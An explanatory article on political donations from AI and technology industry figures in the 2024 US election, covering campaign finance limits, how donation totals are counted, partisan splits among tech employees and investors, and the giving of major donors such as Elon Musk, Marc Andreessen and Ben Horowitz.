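# AI industry political donations in the 2024 US election

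## How does AI industry money reach a federal campaign, and how is it counted?

AI industry political donations are gifts to candidates, parties and political groups from the executives, investors and employees of companies that build or finance artificial intelligence. The 2024 US presidential election was the first in which AI regulation was an active federal issue. In October 2023, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Biden left the race in July 2024 and endorsed Vice President Kamala Harris, who lost to Donald Trump in November. Harris had known the technology industry for years. Michigan Public (2024) described her 2010 speech at Google's campus and named Google, Amazon and Airbnb as companies that her former aides had joined. It also reported a surge in donations after Biden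 withdrew. Several prominent technology founders and investors backed Trump instead.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers federal campaign finance law. Its totals for the 2024 cycle cover 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2024, but the limits on donations to candidates applied from 9 November 2022 to 5 November 2024, according to *Inflation Hits the FEC* (2023), a note on the new limits by the law firm Covington. A cheque written in December 2022 could therefore count towards a donor's 2024 limit but appear in the previous cycle's totals.

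### The routes and their limits

The simplest route is a direct contribution to a candidate. In the 2024 cycle, an individual could give a candidate $3,300 per election, up from $2,900. The primary and general elections count separately, so a candidate could take at most $6,600 from one person. Corporations may not give to federal candidates.

A company may set up a corporate PAC, a political action committee that collects voluntary gifts from its employees. According to the FEC's *Archive of contribution limits*, an individual could give such a committee up to $5,000 a year, and an established PAC could give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. A married couple could give a candidate more, $6,600 per election between them. *Clearing Up Misconceptions About Corporate PACs*, from the law firm Wiley, makes the same comparison with an earlier cycle's figures. Corporate PACs also tend to spend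 their money on congressional and state races. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Michael Beckel of the reform group Issue One explained that they are cautious because a business with customers in both parties has little to gain from picking one candidate.

Bigger cheques to a campaign go through a joint fundraising committee, which takes one payment and divides it among a candidate and party committees within each one's limit. When Trump's version, the Trump 47 Committee, opened in March 2024, its top tier was $814,600 per person. CNN (2024) listed the beneficiaries as Trump's campaign, the leadership PAC that had been paying his legal bills, the Republican National Committee and roughly 40 state parties. The odd-looking figure follows from the FEC's limits if the number of state parties was 39:

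| Recipient | Limit | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's campaign | $3,300 each for primary and general | $6,600 |
| Leadership PAC | $5,000 a year | $5,000 |
| Republican National Committee, main account | $41,300 a year | $41,300 |
| The same committee's convention, legal and building accounts | $123,900 each a year | $371,700 |
| 39 state parties | $10,000 each a year | $390,000 |
| Total | | $814,600 |

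By the summer, one person could give the committee up to $844,600. Three more state parties joining would account for the increase. When the Winklevoss twins, founders of the cryptocurrency firm Gemini, each announced a gift of $1 million in bitcoin, the committee refunded the excess, Reuters reported. Less than one percent of a maximum donation counted as a gift to the candidate's own campaign. Donations this large were impossible before 2014, when the Supreme Court's decision in *McCutcheon v. FEC* ended a limit of $123,200 on what one person could give to all federal candidates, parties and ordinary PACs together over two years. The Democrats' equivalent committee, the Harris Victory Fund, took in $1.15 billion over the cycle, according to ProPublica's *Harris Victory Fund*.

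Anyone who wants to give more than that can give to a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited money but may not give to candidates. In 2010, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government could not ban independent election spending by corporations. An appeals court soon applied the same reasoning to gifts to groups that only spend independently. Companies, including AI firms, may therefore give their own money to super PACs. They may also pay for independent election spending directly, which they must report to the FEC. Andrew Mayersohn, a researcher at OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, offered a rule of thumb in CEDMO's *Netflix did not donate $7 million to Kamala Harris campaign* that a reported federal gift of seven figures has gone to an outside group. He was discussing a $7 million gift from Netflix's co-founder, Reed Hastings, which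 many people online mistook for a gift from the company to Harris's campaign.

Politically active nonprofits, often social-welfare groups under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, can usually spend on elections without naming their donors, so this spending is called "dark money". They have to identify only donors who gave to further a particular communication, and Issue One's *Dark Money Illuminated Report Methodology* notes that this rarely happens, often by design. The Chronicle of Philanthropy used OpenSecrets data to credit 44 big philanthropists with more than $541 million in the cycle, but warned that its tally left out gifts through these nonprofits. Every figure for the AI industry omits them too, so the totals are minimums, and nobody outside the groups knows how much is missing.

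### Canvassing in step with the campaign

A super PAC's spending is supposed to be independent of the candidate. If a group coordinates its spending with a campaign, the law normally treats the money as a contribution, subject to contribution limits. In March 2024 the FEC largely exempted paid door-knocking from that rule.

Texas Majority PAC, a state committee that works to elect Democrats to Texas offices and is not a super PAC, asked the FEC about paying canvassers to visit voters at home with a script and leaflets, after consulting federal candidates about the programme. In *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024), the commission considered two of its regulations. One covers coordinated communications and applies only to broadcast, cable or satellite messages and to "public communications", which include newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, phone banks and other general public advertising.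 The commission reasoned that advertisers usually pay for an audience that somebody else has assembled. Texas Majority PAC would choose the doors itself, and its canvassers would speak to voters face to face, so the commission concluded that the scripts were not public communications.

The other regulation covers coordinated spending on things that are not communications. The commission decided that scripts and leaflets are plainly communications, and it treated the cost of hiring people to deliver them the same way. Paid canvassing therefore fell outside both regulations, since the first covers only public communications.

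If the group gave a campaign its canvassing data for less than the market price, the discount would still be a contribution. Otherwise, any group with a materially identical plan could rely on the opinion, so a request from Texas Democrats came to matter for Trump. Fortune (2024) reported in August that his campaign was leaving much of its paid canvassing to outside groups, including America PAC, the super PAC that Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped create. According to *Elon Musk's America PAC spent about $200 million* (Merica, 2024), the opinion helped America PAC and the campaign coordinate that work.

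Two watchdog groups, Campaign Legal Center and CREW (2026), asked a federal court in May 2026 to set the opinion aside. They argue that the statute counts coordinated spending as a contribution, and that the commission had no authority to create a category that escapes both the limits and full disclosure. Their argument looks strong on the text, because the gap lies between two agency regulations, and the statute cited in the opinion has no obvious exception for door-to-door canvassing. The commission's defence is that it applied those regulations as written. It cannot revisit the matter itself, because it needs four votes to act. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that the commission had only two members in October 2026 and could not enforce the law. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that a Senate committee sent two nominees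 to the full Senate at the start of December.

### From a donation form to an industry total

Suppose an engineer at Google gives $500 to Harris's campaign. The engineer enters their name, address, employer and occupation on the donation form, because the campaign must report these details once a donor's gifts pass $200. After the campaign files its report, the gift appears in the FEC's database with the employer listed more or less as the engineer typed it. If a colleague gives $50, the campaign includes it in a combined total without naming the colleague. Company totals built from named donors therefore overrepresent people who can afford to give more than $200.

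OpenSecrets groups the FEC's records by organisation. It matches the various spellings of an employer's name and counts subsidiaries under their parent company, so the engineer's $500 counts towards Alphabet, Google's owner. It then assigns each organisation to an industry and each industry to a sector. OpenSecrets says an organisation's total combines its PAC's gifts with those of its members, employees and owners and "those individuals' immediate families" (quoted in Swann, 2024, *No, these government agencies didn't donate taxpayer money to Kamala Harris' campaign*). A gift from a founder's spouse may therefore count towards a company where the spouse has never worked.

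Employer names are the least reliable part of the count because donors type them in by hand. One person writes "Google", another "Alphabet" or "DeepMind". Someone who has just sold a company may write "retired" or "self-employed" and not be counted as part of the industry. An investor may name a family office that nobody connects with AI. These errors probably matter little for Alphabet, which has thousands of donors, but a great deal for a small AI laboratory or a single very rich person.

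On a candidate's list of top contributors, a technology company's "contributions" are mostly its employees' own gifts, plus those of owners and relatives and whatever the corporate PAC gave. A line crediting Alphabet with $2.16 million for Harris therefore refers mostly to employees' gifts. Money from the company's own accounts can appear only in wider totals that include outside groups. In August 2024 social media users saw the Defense Department among Harris's top contributors, at $213,460, and concluded that it was spending taxpayers' money on her campaign, though it was on Trump's list as well. Sarah Bryner, OpenSecrets' research director, told Check Your Fact that all of the money came from people who worked at the department (*No, These Government Agencies Didn't Donate To Kamala Harris*, 2024).

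A company's donation total also doesn't necessarily reflect its employees' politics. Semafor's *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics* found that employees of X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. By then Musk, who ran all three companies, had already put more than $75 million behind Trump and other Republicans. Combining his donations with theirs makes the companies look solidly Republican.

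OpenSecrets' total for a sector includes gifts to outside groups, but its party split covers only gifts to candidates and party committees. If a sector's employees gave $1 million to Democratic candidates and one investor gave $50 million to a super PAC supporting Trump, the sector's total would be $51 million and its party split would be 100 percent Democratic. Both figures would be correct, but multiplying them would wrongly suggest that all $51 million supported Democrats.

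OpenSecrets sorts donations into sectors by the donor's employer, and Musk's best-known companies make cars and rockets. His gifts are most likely counted under Transportation because of Tesla, though SpaceX could put them under aerospace and defence instead. Either way, a total for computer and internet companies would leave out Musk, the biggest technology donor of the cycle.

It is also easy to count the same dollar twice. A gift to the Harris Victory Fund appears in the fund's receipts and again in the receipts of the campaign or party that gets a share of it. The FEC's *Independent Expenditure Table 1* lists each committee's own spending, which is largely money from donors, so receipts and spending should never be added together.

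### Who counts as an AI industry donor

OpenSecrets had no AI industry category for the 2024 cycle. Its categories predate the current AI business, so it lists chipmakers under electronics, Google under the internet, and venture capital under finance. Counting AI money therefore has to start with a list of firms and people. A workable list covers AI developers, large technology and chip companies with major AI businesses, and investors with large AI holdings.

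AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI are the clearest examples of AI companies, since nearly all their employees work on AI or sell it. But they were small employers in 2023 and 2024. Counting only these companies would also leave out Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, whose employees' donations OpenSecrets includes in Alphabet's total.

Adding Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia fixes that omission and brings in far more donors, but they include advertising salespeople, warehouse managers and game designers. The occupation that donors list does little to identify AI workers, because "software engineer" covers both people who train AI models and people who maintain an online shopping cart. Figures for these companies are therefore good evidence of how technology workers gave, but only rough evidence of how AI workers did.

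Investors wrote many of the largest cheques, and their motives are the hardest to classify. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has large AI holdings. According to the Brennan Center, the two men gave $70 million to super PACs for the cryptocurrency industry and $7 million to a group supporting Trump. Both are AI investors, but most of that money went to groups set up to influence policy on cryptocurrency rather than AI.

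The total can depend heavily on which companies are counted as part of the AI industry. The newsletter Citation Needed tracks 18 AI-related companies in the 2026 cycle and credits them with $199 million in political contributions. One investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, accounts for 47 percent of that.

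## How did the money divide between Democrats and Republicans?

Donors in communications and electronics, the OpenSecrets sector that contains most of the technology industry, gave $492.7 million in the 2024 cycle. According to OpenSecrets' *Interest Groups*, $331.1 million of this went to candidates and parties, with Democrats receiving 79.0 percent and Republicans 19.8 percent. Of the 13 sectors in the same table, only organised labour gave Democrats a larger share. Energy and transportation donors leaned about as heavily towards Republicans.

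Those percentages exclude the $161.7 million that the sector gave to outside groups. Democratic candidates and parties received about $261.5 million. Democrats' share of the sector's money would be 53 percent if all the outside money had supported Republicans, and 86 percent if it had all supported Democrats. The sector therefore favoured Democrats however the outside money was split, though perhaps by much less than the usual figure indicates.

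The communications and electronics sector is a poor match for the AI industry. It includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies, and it leaves out venture capitalists and probably Musk. Musk's absence matters most, because *Elon Musk donated $288 million in 2024 election, final tally shows* puts his spending on Trump and other Republicans at $288 million or more, which exceeds what the whole sector gave to Democratic candidates and parties.

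A December 2024 Guardian analysis of large technology donors to the presidential race found a very different balance, with $273.2 million (69 percent) for Trump and $120.9 million for Harris. Musk accounted for $242.6 million of Trump's total, and without him Harris's share is 80 percent.

Dropping the biggest donor from only one side is a bit unfair. The largest comparable donor to Harris was probably Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting her, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*. If the Guardian's total includes all of that gift, removing both donors leaves Harris with 73 percent.

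| Large technology donors counted | For Trump | For Harris | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $273.2 million | $120.9 million | Trump, 69% |
| All except Musk | $30.6 million | $120.9 million | Harris, 80% |
| All except Musk and Moskovitz | $30.6 million | $82.9 million | Harris, 73% |

Trump therefore led among large technology donors because of Musk. Musk's $242.6 million still belongs in the total, since a campaign can spend that sum as easily from one donor as from thousands. But the 69 percent doesn't show how other rich people in technology donated.

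### Employees and corporate PACs

Ordinary employees' donations were even more lopsided. *Workers at several large US tech companies overwhelmingly back Kamala Harris* (McLymore, 2024) reported OpenSecrets' figures for five companies on 24 September 2024, six weeks before the election. Harris had taken over Biden's campaign committee, so her totals probably include donations made while he was the candidate.

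| Company | To Harris | To Trump | Trump's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $2.16 million | about $55,000 | 2% |
| Microsoft | $1.1 million | $88,000 | 7% |
| Amazon | $1 million | $116,000 | 10% |
| Apple | $861,000 | $44,000 | 5% |
| Meta | $835,000 | $25,000 | 3% |

The Alphabet figure for Trump is an estimate because McLymore reported only that Harris had received nearly 40 times as much. Trump got about 5 percent across the five companies.

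Most Amazon workers pack or deliver parcels, but Sarah Bryner of OpenSecrets told McLymore that the donations come mostly from corporate employees, who have more money to spare than warehouse staff. Amazon's figures therefore represent its office staff much better than its warehouse workers. Walmart's workers, by comparison, had given the two candidates only about $275,000 in total, with slightly more going to Trump.

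Figures for the full cycle are less one-sided. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025), found that about 80 percent of the money from Google and Microsoft went to Democrats, roughly the same share as for the whole sector. Late donations to Trump are unlikely to explain much of the gap. A company's full total also includes donations to congressional races and donations from its corporate PAC, and the PACs divided their money quite differently from the staff.

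The PACs of Google, Microsoft and Amazon together gave more than $2.3 million to candidates in 2024, and the money leaned Republican, according to OpenSecrets data in Daily AI News' *AI Giant Anthropic Files to Launch 'AnthroPAC' Amid Clash With Trump Administration*. Amazon's employees gave Harris almost nine times what they gave Trump, while the company's PAC, which is also funded by employees, favoured Republicans. The most likely reason is that corporate PACs give to the members of Congress who matter to their business, and Republicans controlled the House of Representatives throughout the cycle. The PAC money is not a sign that these companies wanted Trump to win.

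United for Respect, a group that campaigns on behalf of retail workers, gives a harsher figure for Amazon. *An analysis of Amazon and Bezos activity in the current political cycle* found that PACs linked to the company and to the family of its founder, Jeff Bezos, had spent nearly $17 million, over two-thirds of it on Republicans. Less than a tenth went directly to candidates. Because the total combines the company with the family, it is much larger than a corporate PAC could plausibly reach by itself, and it shows little about which of the two favoured Republicans.

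Some senior managers donated to Harris. Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris’ Tech Embrace Halts Trump Tide and Fills War Chest*, published a week before the election, listed the chief technology officers of Meta and Microsoft among her third-quarter donors, along with Brian Schimpf, a founder of the military technology company Anduril.

### The AI developers

McLymore's comparison didn't cover Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and the 2024 record for the AI developers is limited. They have so few employees that one executive's donations could easily outweigh everyone else's. The Daily Dot reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave just under $300,000 in the cycle, including $41,000 directly to the Democratic National Committee. A partisan split for OpenAI that included his gifts would largely reflect his own giving. The same problem would be far larger for xAI, which Musk founded in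 2023, if his own donations were counted.

Anthropic employees have reportedly given about $998,000 since the 2020 cycle, 82 percent of it to Democrats, but it is unclear who first compiled these figures. They are almost certainly based on the employer names in FEC records and so share the weaknesses of that data.

It is also weak evidence about 2024. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000 and mainly for the 2026 midterms. Subtracting one count from the other suggests that Anthropic's employees gave little more than $100,000 over the three earlier cycles combined. This estimate is rough because the counts may stop on different dates and treat some donors differently. Transformer's average of more than $12,500 per donor implies that only about 70 people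 gave the $880,000.

Some of these donors were choosing between Democrats rather than between the parties. Transformer reported that Anthropic employees supported Alex Bores and Scott Wiener because both candidates favoured stricter rules for AI than their rivals did. Both are Democrats who were running in heavily Democratic districts, where their serious rivals were other Democrats. A donation to either raises the Democratic share but shows little about how the donor regards Republicans.

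Much larger totals for Anthropic come from counting people who don't work there. The Washington Examiner reached its $174 million by adding the gifts of board members and investors to those of Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei had given more than $214,000, some of it to Hillary Clinton, whose last campaign ended more than four years before Anthropic existed. Reed Hastings of Netflix had given over $20 million, but he joined Anthropic's board only in May 2025, after the election. Moskovitz, an early investor, contributed the $38 million for Harris. The article also included $5.6 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It described this as a gift to Biden's 2020 campaign, but contribution limits mean that nearly all of it must have gone elsewhere.

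The article's figures for these four men add up to about $64 million. It also names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as an investor and Democratic donor, but gives no figure for him. The article doesn't show where the remaining $110 million came from. If the $998,000 figure is right, the employees' own gifts across all cycles since 2020 would be less than one percent of the headline total.

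Counting investors might be reasonable if the Washington Examiner article had counted all of them. In the same season, Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion funding round whose investors included Fidelity, Blackstone, funds affiliated with BlackRock, and Goldman Sachs's asset management arm. The article mentioned none of these firms. Most of them belong to OpenSecrets' finance sector, which gave 52 percent to Democrats and 47 percent to Republicans. Counting every investor the way the article counted Moskovitz would probably produce a larger and much less Democratic total.

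A later report covered a wider group of donors. According to its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026*, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published the report in late April 2026. *The $43 Billion Machine* covered Anthropic and the donors of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds work on AI safety. It put their political giving above $611 million, with 99.8 percent going to Democrats, and named Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, among the main funders. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, the organisation's president, Buzzetti, applied the same 99.8 percent figure to Anthropic's founders, board and employees, a far smaller group.

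That narrower claim is hard to reconcile with the 82 percent. Hastings's $20 million would make up most of any total that included the board, so a very high Democratic share is unsurprising. But if the total were around $21 million, 0.2 percent would be about $42,000, whereas the 18 percent of employee money that did not go to Democrats is about $180,000. Either most of that $180,000 went to committees not affiliated with a party, or the counts disagree. Either way, neither percentage measures how the people who build AI at Anthropic divided their money in 2024.

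### Venture capitalists

The evidence for a Republican turn is strongest in venture capital, but published figures also conflict most there. On 19 June 2024, Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, reported that Silicon Valley's most influential venture capitalists had given Democrats $4.29 for every dollar they gave Republicans that year ($11.9 million against $2.8 million), and that their Republican giving had collapsed since 2021–22. But Bloomberg, using OpenSecrets data up to 22 September, reported that venture capitalists had given Republicans a record amount.

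Bloomberg and Pirate Wires measured different things. Bloomberg compared venture capitalists' donations to Republicans with those in earlier cycles. Those donations could set a record even if Democrats received more, and records are common when total political spending keeps growing. Pirate Wires compared donations to the two parties, but only from a selected group of prominent investors. In a small sample, one or two people can reverse the result.

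The dates probably matter more, because Pirate Wires published before most of the relevant money was visible. On 6 June David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that raised $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in*. Committees would not normally report money from that evening until July. Not all of the guests were venture capitalists, but the event raised more than four times the Republican total in Pirate Wires' count. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support for Trump in July. Pirate Wires' claim of a collapse is especially weak because it compares less than half of 2024 with a complete earlier cycle.

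Over 11 years, leading venture capitalists had given Democrats only 20 percent more than Republicans, and Democrats had received more in seven of those years. These investors were never as Democratic as Google's staff, so a strong Republican year would be less of a break with the past than news coverage in 2024 implied.

Some venture capitalists also supported both sides. Bloomberg reported that Horowitz gave $2.5 million to a super PAC supporting Harris three months after he said he would back Trump. Timothy Draper gave to both candidates. More than 100 venture capitalists had signed a letter in August supporting Harris. The September data therefore support a real increase in venture capitalists' giving to Republicans, but don't establish that Republicans received most of their money.

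### Did the industry move, or a few rich donors?

The best comparison over time comes from The Information, which examined donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta. Republicans received 8 percent in the 2018 cycle, 5 percent in 2020 and 15 percent partway through the 2022 cycle. In McLymore's figures for September 2024, Trump received about 5 percent of the money at the same four companies that went to him or Harris. That matches the Republican share in 2020 and does not continue the apparent shift toward Republicans in 2022.

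The match is less exact than it looks because The Information counted gifts to all candidates and PACs, while the 2024 calculation covers only two presidential candidates. Trump may have been less popular with these donors than other Republicans were. The Los Angeles Times' account of the sector's presidential giving up to May 2024 provides some evidence for this. Republicans had received 22.1 percent of $25.8 million, or about $5.7 million, but only $1.4 million went to Trump and groups supporting him. Most of the rest presumably went to his rivals for the nomination. These figures and the 80 percent Democratic share at Google and Microsoft over the full cycle are consistent with a modest move towards Republicans in Congress, but not with a large move towards Trump.

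The Los Angeles Times also looked for donors who had switched sides. In the towns it counted as Silicon Valley, about 3 percent of those who gave to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the following cycle. Many residents there don't work in technology. The count ended too early to include anyone who switched in the summer of 2024, and it would miss former Democratic donors who stopped giving. Still, a mass defection should have produced a higher number.

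Sacks argued that few people showed up in the records because many in Silicon Valley hid their support for Trump. In 2016 more than 140 technology leaders signed a letter calling Trump a disaster for innovation, and critics of the investor Peter Thiel urged companies to cut ties with him for supporting Trump. Trump supporters who feared a similar reaction had good reason to stay under the $200 disclosure threshold or give nothing. The records probably miss some Republican employees for this reason, but they would have to miss a great many to substantially change a ratio of nearly 20 to one. Bloomberg also reported that the stigma had faded by 2024, at least among investors.

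The Washington Post's 2025 study of the 100 wealthiest Americans, quoted by FlowingData, found big swings in their political giving in recent years. It also reported that many of the richest people in technology backed Republicans in 2024. In a group that small, a few decisions can change the total substantially.

Sacks's San Francisco fundraiser for Trump drew about 80 people and raised $12 million, or roughly $150,000 each. Harris raised the same amount in the city in August, at the Palace Hotel, from 700 people, or about $17,000 each. On this evidence, the large swing to Trump in 2024 came from a small number of rich founders and investors, while most technology company employees who donated kept giving to Democrats.

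## Who gave the most, and what did they say they wanted?

Elon Musk gave nearly six times as much as the next-largest AI industry donor. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (2025) cites OpenSecrets' ranking, which shows that Musk gave $291.5 million, Dustin Moskovitz $50.7 million and Marc Andreessen $42.4 million.

Reid Hoffman is harder to rank. *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) found that he and Moskovitz had each given Democrats more than $55 million over four years, including the 2022 midterms. Hoffman isn't in OpenSecrets' top ten for the 2024 cycle, so his total in that ranking must be below Andreessen's.

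Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* has the most useful list of smaller gifts to Trump's side. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, is openly hostile to the companies it covers, but the amounts it lists come from FEC data.

| Donor | AI interest | Main gifts in the 2024 cycle | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI, head of Tesla | $291.5 million, mostly to America PAC | Republican |
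| Dustin Moskovitz | Early investor in Anthropic | $50.7 million, including $38 million to a super PAC for Harris | Democratic |
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | $42.4 million, mostly his share of the firm's gifts to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC | Both parties through Fairshake; Trump |
| Ben Horowitz | Andreessen Horowitz | About $38.5 million, mostly his share of the same gifts | Both parties through Fairshake; Trump, then Harris as well |
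| Reid Hoffman | Founding investor in OpenAI | Under $42.4 million | Democratic |
| Doug Leone | Partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital | $3.3 million, including $1 million to America PAC | Republican |
| Joe Lonsdale | Co-founder of Palantir, head of the venture firm 8VC | $1 million to America PAC | Republican |
| David Sacks | Co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures | $400,000 to super PACs for Trump | Republican |
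| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | About $300,000 | Mostly Democratic |
| Jacob Helberg | Adviser to Palantir | No amount in Public Citizen's list | Republican |

Jeffrey Yass would rank second under a broader definition of the industry. He is a major investor in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and a large AI developer, but he is not in the table because his main business is a trading firm. He and his wife Janine gave $101.1 million, nearly all of it to Republicans by Public Citizen's count. Some of the industry's best-known figures gave little or nothing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made no individual donations in the four years that Brice and Rapp examined, and Jeff Bezos gave no money to Trump's campaign.

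### Musk's $291.5 million

America PAC started without Musk's money. Its first report to the FEC (2024) listed $8.75 million in receipts from April to June. Fortune (2024) named Lonsdale and the Winklevoss twins among the early donors. Musk endorsed Trump in July, after a gunman opened fire at a Trump rally. He then gave the group about $75 million by the end of September and was its only donor that quarter. He gave another $43.6 million in the first half of October, according to Fortune.

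Musk gave America PAC another $119.9 million in the reporting period from 17 October to 25 November, according to *Elon Musk Spent Over a Quarter Billion to Elect Trump* (Shaw and Moore, 2024). He gave $79.2 million of this himself and the other $40.8 million through United States of America Inc., a company he had formed. These contributions made up half of his $238.5 million total for the PAC.

The company's name was on the cheques for America PAC's best-known scheme, which gave $1 million a day to a registered voter in a battleground state who had signed a petition supporting free speech and gun rights. The group also paid $47 to people who persuaded other voters to sign. The Justice Department warned that the payments might break federal law, and Philadelphia's district attorney sued but failed to stop them. Bloomberg's *The World's Richest Man Is Now America's Biggest Political Donor*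 (2024) counted 18 payments of $1 million, which America PAC reported as fees to "spokesperson consultants". It also put the group's spending on canvassing at $86 million.

Musk paid for part of the giveaways after the election. Wright and Leeds-Matthews reported in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election* that he put another $11.2 million into America PAC on 31 December for "petition incentives". Together with the $40.8 million, that makes $52 million, which fits their figure of more than $50 million for the giveaways. The million-dollar prizes account for only about a third of that, so most of it presumably went on smaller payments.

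Voters knew that Musk was behind America PAC, but they could not have known before the election that he was the sole funder of RBG PAC. Its advertisements claimed that Trump and the late Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a firm supporter of abortion rights, agreed in opposing a national abortion ban. The group registered on 16 October, the last day covered by the final pre-election reports. Musk's trust gave it $20.5 million on 24 October, and his name became public in December, as The Hill's *Musk spent at least $250M to help elect Trump, filings show* describes. He also gave $3 million on 22 October to MAHA Alliance, which tried to win over supporters of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. after Kennedy left the race.

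These gifts explain most of the differences between Musk's published totals. The Guardian's $242.6 million covers only the presidential race. It is almost exactly the sum of the $238.5 million for America PAC, $3 million for MAHA Alliance and $1 million in direct contributions that Meyers reported from OpenSecrets data in *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*. If that is how the Guardian reached its figure, it left out RBG PAC. Including RBG PAC gives about $263 million, close to the $264 million that Shaw and Moore counted for super PACs backing Trump. Bloomberg's $274 million was for political groups generally, and the extra $10 million probably went to groups working on congressional races. Adding the New Year's Eve payment gives $285 million. OpenSecrets' total of $291.5 million is about $6 million higher still. Smaller gifts could account for that difference, since Bloomberg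 gave its figure as a minimum.

The OpenSecrets figure is the best measure of what Musk gave in the cycle, but it's more than he spent on Trump. Public Citizen wrongly describes $290 million as backing Trump's candidacy.

Musk said in June 2025, during a public quarrel with Trump, that Trump would have lost without him. Axios' *Such ingratitude* (2025) quoted the claim and gave a slightly higher total of $295 million. Fortune (2024) reported that America PAC's canvassing freed the campaign to spend more on national advertising and on reaching traditionally Democratic groups. Donation records can't show how many votes this won.

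AI policy was at most a minor part of Musk's public case for Trump. Axios' *Meet the billionaires funneling millions into the 2024 race* (2024) identified immigration and transgender issues as themes of his posts on X. He also had business reasons to want a friendly government. SpaceX depends on federal contracts, and Tesla wanted approval for self-driving cars, the business interest most closely linked to AI. The Biden White House had left Tesla out of a 2021 summit on electric vehicles. None of this establishes why he gave, but rules for AI developers such as xAI do not stand out among the likely reasons.

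### Andreessen and Horowitz

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were among the ten biggest donors of the cycle before they gave Trump anything. Chapman and Allison (2024) explained in July, in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*, that the two men ranked so high because their firm had given to Fairshake, which supports or opposes candidates of both parties based on their positions on cryptocurrency.

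The gifts came from the firm, under its legal name, AH Capital Management. The FEC's records attribute half of each to each founder. The dates and amounts in Follow the Crypto's *FairShake* and LittleSis' *Fairshake* give this sequence:

| Date | Firm's gift | Attributed to each founder |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2023 | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 13 December 2023 | $14 million | $7 million |
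| 30 May 2024 | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| 6 November 2024 | $23 million | $11.5 million |
| Total | $67 million | $33.5 million |

The attribution makes it easy to count the money twice. A copy of the May 2024 entries posted by Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, lists the firm's $25 million on one line, followed by a $12.5 million "memo" line for each founder. Adding all three lines gives $50 million. a16z crypto, the firm's cryptocurrency arm, complained about this error in *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC* in August 2024 and said the founders had given Fairshake nothing personally.

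The day before the 2024 vote, Andreessen Horowitz pledged more than $23 million to Fairshake and its affiliates to support candidates in the 2026 midterms, according to Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024). The payment arrived the day after the vote, so it counts as the firm's last gift of the 2024 cycle. ProPublica's *Fairshake POST-GENERAL Filings* lists $23.0 million in receipts for the period, almost all of which must have been this payment.

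The published totals are consistent once the late gift is included. By May 2024, the firm had given $47 million to Fairshake and its associated committees, $3 million more than Fairshake alone had received. Adding the $23 million makes $70 million, the figure Massoglia (2025) reported for crypto super PACs in *Money in Politics Roundup*. OpenSecrets' $42.4 million for Andreessen must also include the late gift, because his other known donations are too small to reach that total. Without it, his giving for the 2024 election would be about $31 million.

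Donations supporting Trump were much smaller. Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* reported in October that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $2.5 million to the super PAC Right for America, and that Andreessen had given $844,600 to Trump's joint fundraising committee. Trump's allies set up the super PAC in January 2024, according to FactCheck.org's profile *Right for America* (2024). Its biggest donors were Isaac Perlmutter, the former chairman of Marvel Entertainment, and his wife Laura, who had given $25 million by October. LittleSis lists $4.5 million from Andreessen to Right for America, so he probably gave it another $2 million after the October report. That would also explain why Massoglia puts the two men's gifts to the group at $7 million.

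They gave their reasons in a 90-minute podcast in July, which Fortune summarised. The main one was the Biden administration's proposal for a 25 percent annual tax on the unrealised gains of people worth more than $100 million. Under such a tax, a founder whose shares rose by $40 million in a funding round could owe $10 million in cash without having sold any. Andreessen called the proposal "the final straw" and argued that founders would have to keep selling parts of their companies to pay the tax, and that venture capital would end.

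They accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush the cryptocurrency industry through lawsuits instead of setting rules. They also objected to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Andreessen predicted that it would create "an OPEC of AI", meaning a cartel of companies large enough to cope with the regulation, though the order did not reserve AI development for anyone. By his account, White House officials also told them privately that the government could classify areas of mathematics, as it had once classified nuclear physics. The order did not classify any mathematics.

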